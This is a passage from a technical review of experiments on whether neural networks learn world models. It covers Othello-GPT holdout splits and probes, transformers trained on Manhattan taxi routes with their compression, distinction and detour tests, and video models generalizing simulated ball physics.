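| 1, Black | C5 traps D5 against E5, and D5 turns black | D6 traps D5 against D4, and D5 turns black |
| 2, White | C6 traps D5 against E4, and D5 turns white | C6 traps D5 against E4, and D5 turns white |
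| 3, Black | D6 traps D5 against D4, and D5 turns black | C5 traps D5 against E5, and D5 turns black |

Both games now have black discs on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5, white discs on C6 and E4, and White to move. If random play chooses every legal move equally often, one C5 game in 12 and one training game in 36 reach this board after three moves. That is more than half a million training games, so the split has an equivalence leak.

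Li and colleagues acknowledge the leak in a footnote. They reply that they aimed to prevent memorization of the input, and that the network receives only moves, never boards. That is a fair defence of their claim, but later readers have sometimes taken the holdout to show more. *Representation in large language models* (2025), for example, describes the network as never having seen a large number of possible board configurations. The holdout guarantees this only for boards on which D6, E3 and F4 are all empty. The first move must fill one of the four opening squares, and discs never leave the board, so such a board must come from a C5 game. These boards become rare as the game goes on.

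The four openings are also equivalent by symmetry. The starting position looks the same after a half-turn or a reflection in either diagonal, and these transformations map C5 to F4, E3 and D6. Every held-out game therefore has three counterparts in the remaining part of the tree. A program with the symmetries built in could use these counterparts, but the network starts with arbitrary tokens and would have to learn the symmetries first. An experimenter can't rule out this shortcut by removing the counterparts too, because no games would be left.

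Checking whether moves are legal is also a lenient test. White's legal replies to C5, the missing opening, are C4, C6 and E6, the same as its replies to D6. A network that treated C5 as D6 would still make a legal second move.

### The split for the probe

Because low error on legal moves doesn't show how the network predicts them, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%. The best nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network, had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

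The probe has its own train/test split. Li and colleagues paired activations with the true state of the board and randomly assigned 80% of the pairs to training and 20% to testing, so positions from one game can fall on both sides. If the data include every position of a game, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that the position just before or just after a mid-game test position is in the training set. A move that flips two discs changes only 3 of the 64 squares, so copying the board from one move earlier would give an error of about 5%.

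A small probe probably could not memorize enough games to exploit this fully, and copying would still not achieve an error rate as low as 1.7%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) provide better evidence in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They tested their probe on 1,000 whole games that it had not been trained on. Although the probe was only linear, it classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 61.8% for guessing the most common state of each square at each move.

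The linear probe worked because Nanda and colleagues labelled discs "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of black or white. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, so its colour is an XOR of ownership and turn, which a linear probe cannot compute from those two facts. The earlier linear probe failed because it was trained to predict colour, even though the board state was linearly encoded in terms of "mine" and "yours".

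Splitting by game removes the near-copies, but a probe can still do some of the computation itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. The experimenter gives each distinct input token a fixed random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. If the probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network. The untrained network in Li and colleagues' experiment similarly shows how much a probe can work out from a scrambled record of the moves.

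A block holdout instead tests whether the probe has found one consistent representation or a patchwork that works only near its training data. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes to predict the locations of places from a language model's activations. They split the places at random, and also tried withholding whole regions from training. The probes did worse on the withheld regions but still better than chance.

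In Othello, an experimenter could train the probe for one square using only boards where a particular adjacent square is empty or "yours", then test it on boards where that adjacent square is "mine". Adjacent discs often share a colour, so a probe that partly relied on the neighbouring square would do worse on the test boards.

### Editing the board

Even an accurate probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missing legal moves and included illegal ones as errors. Changing the activations reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

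In another thousand cases, the edited board was one that no legal game can reach, so no held-out set of games could provide this test. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The activations were also far from anything in training, which makes these cases good evidence that the network's choice of moves depends on its representation of the board.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, and erasing one left 0.02.

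But the network may also use something other than the board representation. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves could increasingly often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler circuits may suffice late in the game, when most empty squares have discs around them and are more likely to be legal moves. Editing the board representation still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board representation and simpler circuits.

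### One procedure or many local rules

Othello-GPT can't follow a whole game by updating the board after each move, as a person would, because each update depends on the last one and the network has only eight layers for up to 60 moves. In 2024 researchers proposed that it instead uses a "bag of heuristics", meaning many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these rules. If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a particular neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is often right, but if the player chose A4 to trap discs along a diagonal, the discs on B4 and C4 may not have changed colour. Other neurons then have to correct the mistake.

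To find out how common such rules are, Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, predicting its activation from the state of the board, the last move and the discs just flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced such neurons with the trees' outputs, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they deleted the neurons.

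They also deleted only the neurons that should respond to one particular pattern of discs. For squares outside the central 4-by-4 area, this reduced the probability of the move that the pattern made legal to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal. So the neurons are specific to their pattern, but in most cases the network still gave the move a substantial probability without them.

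Local rules don't account for everything the network does. Singh and colleagues cite 2025 work by Maar that identified circuits that carry changes in disc ownership from one move to the next, and they describe these circuits as explicitly not rule-based. They also say the neurons their trees fail to describe probably take part in more distributed computations.

The dispute is mostly about how the network computes the board, not whether it represents one. A network can assemble an accurate and causally important board representation from hundreds of local rules. If a world model is defined as a representation of states and rules, this would be strong evidence that the network represents the states but weaker evidence that it represents the rules, because it would have learned many special cases of the trapping rule instead of the rule itself.

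The C5 holdout can't distinguish between these possibilities. Except for a few patterns in the opening moves, the local patterns in C5 games also occur in games with other openings, so a table of local heuristics would have had nearly all the training examples it needed to do well on the held-out games.

Rare positions might reveal gaps in the rules the network has learned, but the usual error rate counts only its top choice. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. The total grows as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The network is noticeably less reliable by this measure than by its 0.01% top-choice error rate, but the measure doesn't show whether faulty local rules are the cause.

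### Random games and championship games

Li and colleagues also trained a version of Othello-GPT on championship games. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested both versions on pairs of openings. The compression test checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two openings that reach the same board, like the pair traced above. The distinction tests check whether the model correctly separates openings that reach different boards.

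| Model | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The result for random games partly fills the gap left by the C5 holdout. It shows that the model treats different routes to the same board alike, as a model that tracks the board should. But Vafa and colleagues tested only boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached. Random games seldom share a board after about the first ten moves, so the 0.98 applies mainly to openings.

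The championship model's zero on compression is less damning than it looks. For each board, Vafa and colleagues took two openings that reach it and sampled 30 complete continuations after one of them. The model failed if any move in those continuations had a probability of 1% or less after the other opening. With more than a thousand moves to check, a few close to the threshold are enough to fail. An ideal predictor of expert play might fail too, because although the legal moves are the same after both openings, the order of the opening moves can indicate who is playing and what they will do next.

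Vafa and colleagues' detour test avoids this problem because the model only has to make legal moves. While the model played out a game, they sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one. Without these detours, the model trained on championship games and the one trained on random games both produced only valid games. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, 66% of the championship model's games were valid, and with a 10% chance, only 5% were. The share of valid games for the model trained on random games stayed at 97% or above, even when half its moves were replaced.

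With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about 55% of 60-move games contain no detour. If all of those games were valid, only about a quarter of the games with a detour stayed valid to the end.

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) ran a milder version of this test in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*. They gave the championship model 1,000 random legal games and asked for the next move at each point. Its moves were legal 95% of the time on average, and 88% of the time after 15 moves. This is compatible with Vafa and colleagues' result, which looks much worse, because the same model scores far lower when whole games are counted instead of single moves. A model that makes 54 moves in a game, each legal with probability 0.95, will complete only about 6% of its games without an error.

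The 95% should also be compared with a better baseline than the untrained network. A program that picked any empty square next to an opposing disc would often choose a legal move, especially late in the game, without knowing the colour of any disc further away. The model's accuracy was lowest between moves 10 and 30, which suggests that it may partly rely on memorized openings early on and on this kind of guess later.

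Li and colleagues' results already distinguished the two models, although Vafa and colleagues say that existing tests did not. The championship model's top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the other model, and the best nonlinear probe had an error of 9.4% on the championship model and 1.7% on the other. The new tests show more clearly what follows from this difference.

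The difference in how well models learn the rules from random and expert games may come from both the kind of play and the amount of data. Random games cover more of the tree, since experts avoid bad moves and leave most of it unexplored. But the synthetic training set also had 20 million games, nearly 180 times as many as the roughly 112,000 in the championship set. Training a model on 112,000 random games would show how much each factor contributes.

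### Other models and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that the models learned the board's layout as well as how to play, and found that the board features were very similar across models. The original result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one architecture, but this similarity doesn't show whether the models learned a general trapping rule or many local ones.

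A stronger test changes the rules but keeps the moves. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers on pairs of Othello-like games that use the same 64 squares. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line. The same sequence of moves can therefore be legal in both games but lead to different boards, so a model can't get both right by associating each sequence with a single board.

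Models trained on mixtures of two games predicted nearly optimally in both and represented the two kinds of board in much the same way. When Chawla and colleagues edited a model's representation of the board in one game using the probe from the other, the edit worked nearly as well as with the matching probe. This suggests that the models represent "this square is mine" in a format that is not tied to one set of rules.

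Another variant, DelFlank, removes trapped discs from the board and allows a move next to any of the player's own discs. Some long sequences are legal in both standard Othello and DelFlank, but random DelFlank play almost never produces them. Chawla and colleagues expected about 19 of 20 million DelFlank training games to be legal under both sets of rules up to move 10, and at most one or so beyond move 12. On these shared sequences, the DelFlank probe classified about 67% of squares correctly at layer 5, while the standard Othello probe classified about 99% correctly.

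This apparent failure of the DelFlank world model on unfamiliar cases is hard to count against the network. In the training data, a long sequence that is legal in both games almost certainly comes from standard Othello, so the best prediction is to treat it as standard Othello, and tracking a DelFlank board would not have improved the network's predictions. When Chawla and colleagues pushed the activations in layer 2 towards DelFlank, the probe's accuracy at layer 5 rose to 77.4%, so the network had kept some ability to compute the DelFlank board.

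### Withholding boards instead of sequences

Li et al. withheld sequences, Vafa et al. and Rohekar et al. changed the style of play, and Chawla et al. changed the rules, but none of them withheld boards. The obvious way to withhold boards is to choose a set of them, add their rotations and reflections, and delete every training game that passes through any board in the expanded set. The test then uses games that reach the chosen boards.

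Every game passes through about 60 boards, so the size of the withheld set strongly affects how many games remain. If the experimenter withholds a random 20% of all boards, the probability that a game contains none of them is 0.8⁶⁰, or about one in 650,000, so only about 30 of 20 million games remain. Withholding 1% of boards keeps about 55% of the games. The experimenter can also withhold 20% of the boards that occur after one particular move, such as the eighth, which keeps 80% of the games. An early move is better because later boards hardly ever recur, so a random split already withholds most of them.

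This split would defeat a table that stores the legal moves for each board. It would not defeat local heuristics, because a withheld board still consists of familiar patterns. To test those, the experimenter has to withhold a pattern. For instance, a move on A1 can be legal because the opponent has discs on A2, A3 and A4 and the player has one on A5. The experimenter would:

1. Delete every training game in which this pattern ever appears with A1 empty, whichever player it favours.
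2. Keep games in which A1 traps one or two discs along the same edge, so that the network can learn that these squares form a line.
3. Keep games in which three discs in a row are trapped elsewhere, including along the other edges.
4. Test only on positions where no other line makes A1 legal.

A network with a separate rule for each pattern on each square has no training example of this pattern, but a network with a general trapping rule should recognize the move. The training data are enough to determine the answer if trapping works the same way along every line. Missing the move would therefore suggest that the network's rules are local, but it would not show that the network doesn't represent the board. A probe could test whether the network still represents A2 to A5 correctly in the positions where it misses the move.

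## Manhattan taxi routes: a failed test and a faithful map

Vafa and colleagues developed their compression, distinction and detour tests mainly for a street map, and also applied them to Othello. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan and found that almost every move the models predicted was legal, but used the tests to argue that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map". Two years later, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the activations of one of these models and found an almost complete map.

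### Three ways to drive through a city

The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each running one way between neighbouring intersections. A training example gives an origin and a destination, lists the moves between them as compass directions (north, north-east and so on), and finishes with an end marker. Each intersection has an arbitrary token, and the input never names the intersections along the way, so a network can infer the taxi's position only from the origin and the moves.

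Vafa and colleagues made three training sets:

- Shortest routes: 2.9 million routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides.
- Noisy shortest routes: 31 million routes, each the shortest after random changes to the street lengths that imitate traffic.
- Random walks: 91 million routes that start anywhere and turn at random for 3 to 100 moves. The destination is wherever the walk ends.

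They split each set at random but kept each origin-destination pair entirely in training or entirely in test, so a table that stores a whole route for each pair would fail. The split doesn't hold out any intersections or streets. The shortest routes also have a partial leak, because any stretch of a shortest route is itself a shortest route between its two ends, and the answer for a held-out pair may therefore occur inside a longer training route. The network would still have to find that stretch, since the longer route has a different origin or destination.

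On held-out pairs, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid, meaning they used only real streets and reached the destination. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

### Why legal moves are weak evidence

The usual next-move test checks only whether a model's top prediction is legal, and all three models scored almost 100%. Vafa and colleagues show that such a score can be weak evidence of a world model, using a version of Connect Four in which play continues until the board is full. If each of the seven columns has room for 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board.

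Legal moves are harder to guess in Manhattan, where half of the intersections have at most two exits. But many intersections allow exactly the same moves. Beckmann and colleagues sorted 4,516 intersections by their legal moves and found only 104 groups. A network that always identified the right group could predict legal moves perfectly without distinguishing the intersections within each group.

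### Compression and distinction on a street with four intersections

In a simple example, one two-way street has four intersections, A, B, C and D, from west to east. A taxi can drive east or west but can't leave the street at either end.

| Intersection | Legal next moves | "East, east" | "West, west" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | east | legal | illegal |
| B | east, west | legal | illegal |
| C | east, west | illegal | legal |
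| D | west | illegal | legal |

B and C allow the same next moves, so a test of single moves can't separate them, but "east, east" is legal only from B. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that for any two states in a system with no redundant states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long, so Vafa and colleagues test whole sequences.

The compression test uses two routes to the same state. Starting from A, "east" and "east, east, west" both lead to B, so a network that tracks the taxi should accept the same continuations after either route. As in Othello, the network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%, and rejecting even one of 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure.

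The distinction test uses routes to different states, such as "east" (to B) and "east, east" (to C). The relevant continuations, such as "east, east" and "west, east, east, east", are legal from B but become illegal from C only at the last move. Recall is the share of these that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Among all the continuations that the network separates in this way, precision is the share that are also legal from B and illegal from C on the map.

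Neither test is enough alone. A program that always allows both directions treats all routes alike, so it would get a perfect compression score on this street but zero distinction recall.

In Manhattan, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination. The table shows the three models' scores. The probe column gives the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the current intersection from the last layer.

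| Training routes | Next-move test | Probe | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression score depends heavily on the acceptance threshold. For the random-walk model, it was 0.16 with a threshold of 10% and 0.99 with a threshold of one in a million. But at the lower threshold the model accepted nearly everything, so distinction recall fell to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues conclude that no threshold makes the model look coherent on both tests.

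As with the championship games in Othello, the low scores of the two shortest-route models are partly due to the tests themselves. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, so it would reject many legal continuations even if it had a perfect map. The test routes are also random walks, which these models' training data did not include.

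### Detours and a reconstructed map

As in Othello, the detour test is fairer to these models because any legal route counts. After each forced move, the experimenters make sure the taxi can still arrive within 100 moves. This table gives the percentage of valid routes when the forced moves are random.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
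| Noisy shortest | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes in the test set average about 39 moves. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about 68% of routes that long have no detour (0.99³⁹). The model's 69% success rate therefore suggests that a single detour nearly always made it fail. The training data included the streets around the detour, but never in a route that had already taken a detour, so it didn't cover this case. A learner could have handled it by assuming that the exits of an intersection don't depend on how the taxi got there.

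Longer training does not seem to help. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the shortest routes for 30 epochs and got almost the same scores. At a 1% detour rate, 69% of its routes were valid, and its compression score was 0.11. Their best alternative method, which also trains the model to predict later moves and its own later activations, raised these scores to 73% and 0.14.

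Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's routes. They sampled 6,400 random origin-destination pairs and traced the model's route for each pair over the true intersections. When the model made a move where no street existed, the drawing algorithm added one, choosing the endpoint that made the largest number of the following moves legal. The map drawn from the random-walk model had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others.

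As a control, they took valid routes and relabelled moves at random at the model's error rate. The resulting map looked much closer to Manhattan, and they conclude that the model did not simply have a correct map and make occasional mistakes. But a model with a correct map could still produce the tangled drawing if it lost track of its position, which the control doesn't test. After a relabelled move, the rest of the route still fits the true streets, so the algorithm will usually draw the false street on top of a real one. A model that mistakes its position may continue with moves that belong somewhere else, and the algorithm then has to draw a nonexistent street to get there.

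The random pairs also differed from those in training, and the share of valid routes fell from above 95% on training-like pairs to between 65% and 80% on random ones, depending on the model. Vafa and colleagues anticipated this objection and drew more maps from pairs sampled as in training, which also had impossible streets. But those maps used 50,000 routes, and the algorithm never removes a street it has added, so even a low error rate will leave many false streets if the sample is large enough.

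### The map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann and colleagues studied the random-walk model, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. For each intersection, they averaged the activations at a given layer over training rides passing through it, then subtracted the average over all intersections to get a direction in activation space. They read the taxi's position on new rides by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method identified 99.6% of intersections correctly at least 90% of the time.

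A map must show how streets connect places, as well as the places themselves. These connections were tested with eight linear probes, one for each compass direction, trained to predict the next intersection from the activations at the current one. A quarter of the starting intersections were held out of the probes' training data. At these intersections, the probes picked the correct next intersection out of 4,516 candidates 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% with shuffled answers.

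This split is better than one that only holds out rides, but it could be stricter. Latitude and longitude can also be read very accurately from the intersections' directions, so a probe might learn that "north" shifts the activations by a regular amount and then find the intersection nearest to that point. Holding out a whole neighbourhood would make this interpolation harder. A separate experiment supports the map without training a probe. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's direction into averaged activations and supplied a move, the correct next intersection's direction grew the most for 76.6% of the streets tested.

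They also checked that the network uses the taxi's position when it chooses a move. They picked two intersections, each one move from the same destination but requiring different moves to reach it. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted the direction for that intersection from the activations at layer 11 and added the direction for the other. In 93.0% of 200 cases, the network then chose the correct move for the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8.0% of cases when the edit used random intersections.

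The network's ability to reach a destination is partly separate from its ability to choose legal moves. The network also represents the compass bearing of the destination. When the experimenters removed this representation, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but arrivals fell from 94% to 23% on trips that started 18 to 32 moves from the destination.

### Where the position signal fails

If the map is this accurate, something else must explain the failed tests. Beckmann and colleagues repeated the rides used to reconstruct the map and found that 81% reached the destination and only 8.5% included an illegal move, so about half of the failures involved no false street.

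The illegal moves are concentrated in unusual rides. A random walk of 60 moves often ends near its start, so training rides typically begin only 9 moves from their destination by the shortest legal route. The test pairs are a median of 32 moves apart. The model also wanders like the rides in its training data, so it can make many moves and still be far from its destination. States with at least 60 moves taken and 20 or more still to go make up 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides and 5.4% of those in the test, but 57.4% of the rides that leave the street map do so from these states.

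In these states, the signal for the current intersection becomes weaker. The directions for more than 4,500 intersections overlap, since most of their variation fits into 244 dimensions. When the correct signal is weak and the background activity is strong, another intersection's direction can dominate, and the network favours moves that are legal there. This often doesn't lead to an illegal move, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. But if the other intersection has different legal moves, the route may include a street that doesn't exist.

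Interventions support this account. When Beckmann and colleagues weakened the position signal and added noise in states where the network had correctly represented its location, the network began to make illegal moves. In states that had led to illegal moves, removing the noise or restoring the signal made those moves much less likely, while random edits of the same size had little effect.

The detour test creates the same conditions. A single forced move disturbed the position signal no more than a move the model chose. But repeated forced moves away from the destination kept the taxi far from it late in the ride.

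The result for compression is the most surprising. The test is supposed to show whether a network recognizes that two routes lead to the same place. In 146 pairs of routes, the experimenters could read the correct shared intersection from the activations at the end of both routes every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. So these failures arose later, during the sampled continuations. The experimenters then kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination:

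| Moves to the destination | Median length of continuation | Compression score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.983 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.933 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 0.167 |

Longer continuations give the model more chances to fail, but length can't fully explain the falling scores. The last three rows have continuations of nearly the same length, and the score still drops from 0.700 to 0.167.

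Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) had already made the test pairs easier in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. They limited the pairs to 50 moves instead of 100, so that errors would reflect the map more than long-range planning. Their ordinary model, which was smaller than the original and trained on the random walks for six epochs instead of one, scored 0.65 on compression. When Beckmann and colleagues gave that model the original test, it scored 0.523, almost the same as the original model's 0.524. The higher compression score therefore probably came from the easier pairs, not the extra training.

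The extra training may have helped in another way. Intersections could be decoded about equally well from the two models, but the smaller one made position-tracking errors about a third as often, and 96.7% of its routes stayed on real streets. A model can therefore produce better routes without having a better map.

### How much the position signal explains

The most direct test of the explanation is to strengthen the correct position signal throughout a ride. Beckmann and colleagues did this by adding the direction of the true intersection after every move:

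| Test | Without help | With the position reinforced | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides with only legal moves | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Rides that arrive despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

(The detours here are the hardest kind, in which the experimenters force the model's least likely legal move three-quarters of the time.)

The improvement in legal moves is large, but about three-quarters of the detour failures and two-thirds of the compression failures remain. Some of these may come from planning, since a model can represent its position correctly and still run out of moves or stop in the wrong place. The edit might also be too crude to restore the position signal fully. A weak position signal is a well-supported cause of the failures, but it has not been shown to be the only one.

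The edit also supplies the taxi's current position, which the network was supposed to track itself. Its success shows that the network can use its map when given the correct position. The network's failure to track the taxi still counts against it, because tracking is part of the task and the probes were meant to find a representation of the current state.

### The models trained on shortest routes

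The reply does not rescue the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to all three, reading each model's position on held-out rides of the kind it had trained on:

| Training routes | Intersections read reliably | Edits that usually work | Next intersection found | Full set of legal moves found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 18.1% |
| Noisy shortest | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 22.3% |
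| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 99.4% |

The low figures in the first column are partly due to a strict criterion, because an intersection counts only if the averaging method identifies it correctly at least 90% of the time. In the shortest-route model, that method was right 53.9% of the time overall and a trained linear probe was right 92.3% of the time, so the model contains a good deal of information about its position. But editing the encoded position changed the next move as predicted in only 26.8% of cases, compared with more than 80% in the random-walk models, so the model apparently makes little use of the information in this form.

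The gap between the two largest models suggests that the kind of route matters, since more training data can't easily explain it. The noisy-shortest model has the same architecture as the random-walk model and processed more tokens (8.4 billion against 4.7 billion), although it saw fewer distinct routes. This is a cleaner comparison than the one between championship and random Othello games, where the random set was also far larger. On a shortest route, the direction of the destination is a strong clue to the next move, and both shortest-route models learned to represent that direction. A network trained on random walks benefits more from learning every exit.

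### From a failed test to a missing map

All three models passed the next-move test on held-out pairs, but only the random-walk model contained a detailed map that it clearly used, so passing was poor evidence of a map. The tests devised by Vafa and colleagues were better evidence, because the random-walk model scored far above the others on them. Its near-perfect distinction scores already suggested that it could tell intersections apart.

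It was a mistake to infer from the random-walk model's remaining failures that its map was incoherent. This assumes that a network with a good map would pass, which holds only if the test demands no more of the network's other abilities than training did. Here the network also had to keep track of its position over unusually long and distant rides. Plotting failures against distance, or moving the destination while keeping the routes fixed, could have revealed the problem without looking inside the network. Compression scores also need a check on basic competence. Early in one training run, a model scored 0.404 on compression when only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets, because its continuations could be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

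Whether an unreliable map counts as a world model depends on how closely it has to meet the definition. Li and colleagues accept a simple function of the activations that only approximately matches the true state. They treat an approximate match as evidence of a world model that explains only part of a network's behaviour. They also define a "local" world model, which holds for only some states of the world.

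The random-walk model meets these conditions. Even on the difficult rides, a probe could read its position with 99% accuracy. The representation is learned, since a probe on an untrained network was right only 10% of the time. It also seems to be emergent, because the output mostly shows which moves are legal, and many intersections allow the same moves. The position edits show that the representation is causal. The evidence about streets goes beyond what the definition requires.

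The shortest-route model is harder to classify. A linear probe can read its position about as well as many researchers would require, but the edits had only a weak effect, so it only partly meets the causal condition. Calling both networks' representations "world models" would hide the difference that matters most when a road is closed. With random detours at half of all moves, one model completed 97% of its routes and the other completed none.

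## Simulated physics: unseen values, unseen combinations and new tasks

Board positions and street intersections are discrete. In simulated physics, speeds, sizes and masses vary continuously, so an experimenter can hold out a range of values from training as well as a combination of values. The same physical law can also be used for more than one task. The law that determines a planet's next position also determines the force on the planet, so an experimenter can train a network on positions and test it on forces.

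### Balls outside the training range

*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested whether video models learn the laws of motion from simulated balls. In one task a ball moved at constant speed, in another two balls collided without losing energy, and in a third a ball fell along a parabola. The networks were diffusion models, which generate a video by gradually removing noise. Each received the first three frames, enough to work out the velocities, and generated the rest. The error was the average difference between the generated velocities and the correct ones.

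They varied the number of training videos from 30,000 to 3 million and the size of the network from 22 million to 310 million parameters. *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (2025) lists the errors, including these for the smallest and largest networks:

| Network | Training videos | Constant speed: in range | Constant speed: out of range | Collision: in range | Collision: out of range |
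|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30,000 | 0.022 | 0.435 | 0.027 | 0.187 |
| Small | 3 million | 0.015 | 0.288 | 0.023 | 0.153 |
| Large | 30,000 | 0.015 | 0.378 | 0.024 | 0.270 |
| Large | 3 million | 0.012 | 0.427 | 0.015 | 0.161 |

The best in-range result for constant speed is almost perfect, because measuring the true videos in the same way gives an error of 0.010. Out of range, the errors are about 7 to 34 times larger. Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling has little effect on these errors or makes them worse. That is fair for the large network at constant speed, but more data reduced the small network's error by a third and also helped both networks on collisions. A hundred times more data therefore helped in some cases but did not solve the problem.

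The constant-speed test is reasonably fair. A program that measured the speed in the first three frames and kept it constant would pass at any speed. The training videos don't rule out that very fast balls slow down, but assuming that one law holds at all speeds settles the answer. *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* describes a method that represents the motion as a program. After training on 10 or 100 videos, the method had lower out-of-range errors on this task than any of the video models. The language model it uses may already contain some knowledge of physics, so this result doesn't show that the videos alone are enough.

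### Gaps inside the range

Kang and colleagues also removed values from the middle of the range. In one experiment, they trained the model on speeds from 1.0 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4.0. When the first frames showed a ball moving at a speed between these ranges, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of them. With a narrower gap, most of the generated speeds were right.

For collisions, they removed squares from the table of the two balls' initial velocities, much as Hu and colleagues did with addition. This time the networks did well inside the holes, even large ones, but badly beyond the outer edge of the training data. With only two velocities to vary, the convex hull is a more useful guide to where networks will generalize than it is for photographs or strings of bits.

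But success inside the holes is weak evidence that the networks had learned the conservation laws. If the balls have masses m₁ and m₂ and initial velocities v₁ and v₂, the first ball's velocity after the collision is

v₁′ = [(m₁ − m₂)v₁ + 2m₂v₂] / (m₁ + m₂).

For fixed masses, this is linear in the velocities, so averaging the entries on either side of a hole in the velocity table gives exactly the right answer, as it does for addition.

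Averaging would have filled the gap in speeds too, but the network failed there. The results may differ because each speed inside a square hole still appears in training with other speeds for the second ball, whereas the speeds in the gap appear in no training video.

### Which training case does the network copy?

Kang and colleagues argue that the networks imitate similar training cases. They trained one network on videos of fast balls moving right and another on the same videos plus their mirror images, then tested both on slow balls. The second network sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction. They suggest that it matched the ball most closely to a mirrored training video, but which video is closest depends on how similarity is measured. A ball with velocity 1.0 is closer to the slowest rightward training ball, at 2.5, than to any leftward one, so a nearest-neighbour program that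 compared velocities would speed the ball up instead of reversing it.

Experiments tested which features matter most in the matching by putting pairs of them in conflict. For example, all the training videos showed red balls or blue squares, and the test videos began with a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 tests, the network kept the colour and changed the shape just after the given frames, so the blue ball became a square and the red square became a ball. Comparisons of all six pairs ranked the features, from most to least likely to be kept, as colour, size, velocity and shape.

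The evidence for this order is stronger for some attributes than for others. Shape clearly ranked below every other attribute. Colour overrode velocity in one test, where slow blue balls sped up because the blue balls in training had all been fast. The networks mostly combined size and velocity correctly, with a slight preference for size at extreme values. They also processed video in a form compressed by a separate, pretrained network, which may have represented colour more prominently than shape.

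These tests are less fair than the constant-speed test, because "objects keep their shape" and "blue objects are square" both fit every training video. They show that the networks follow the second rule, although a person would clearly choose the first.

### More combinations or more data?

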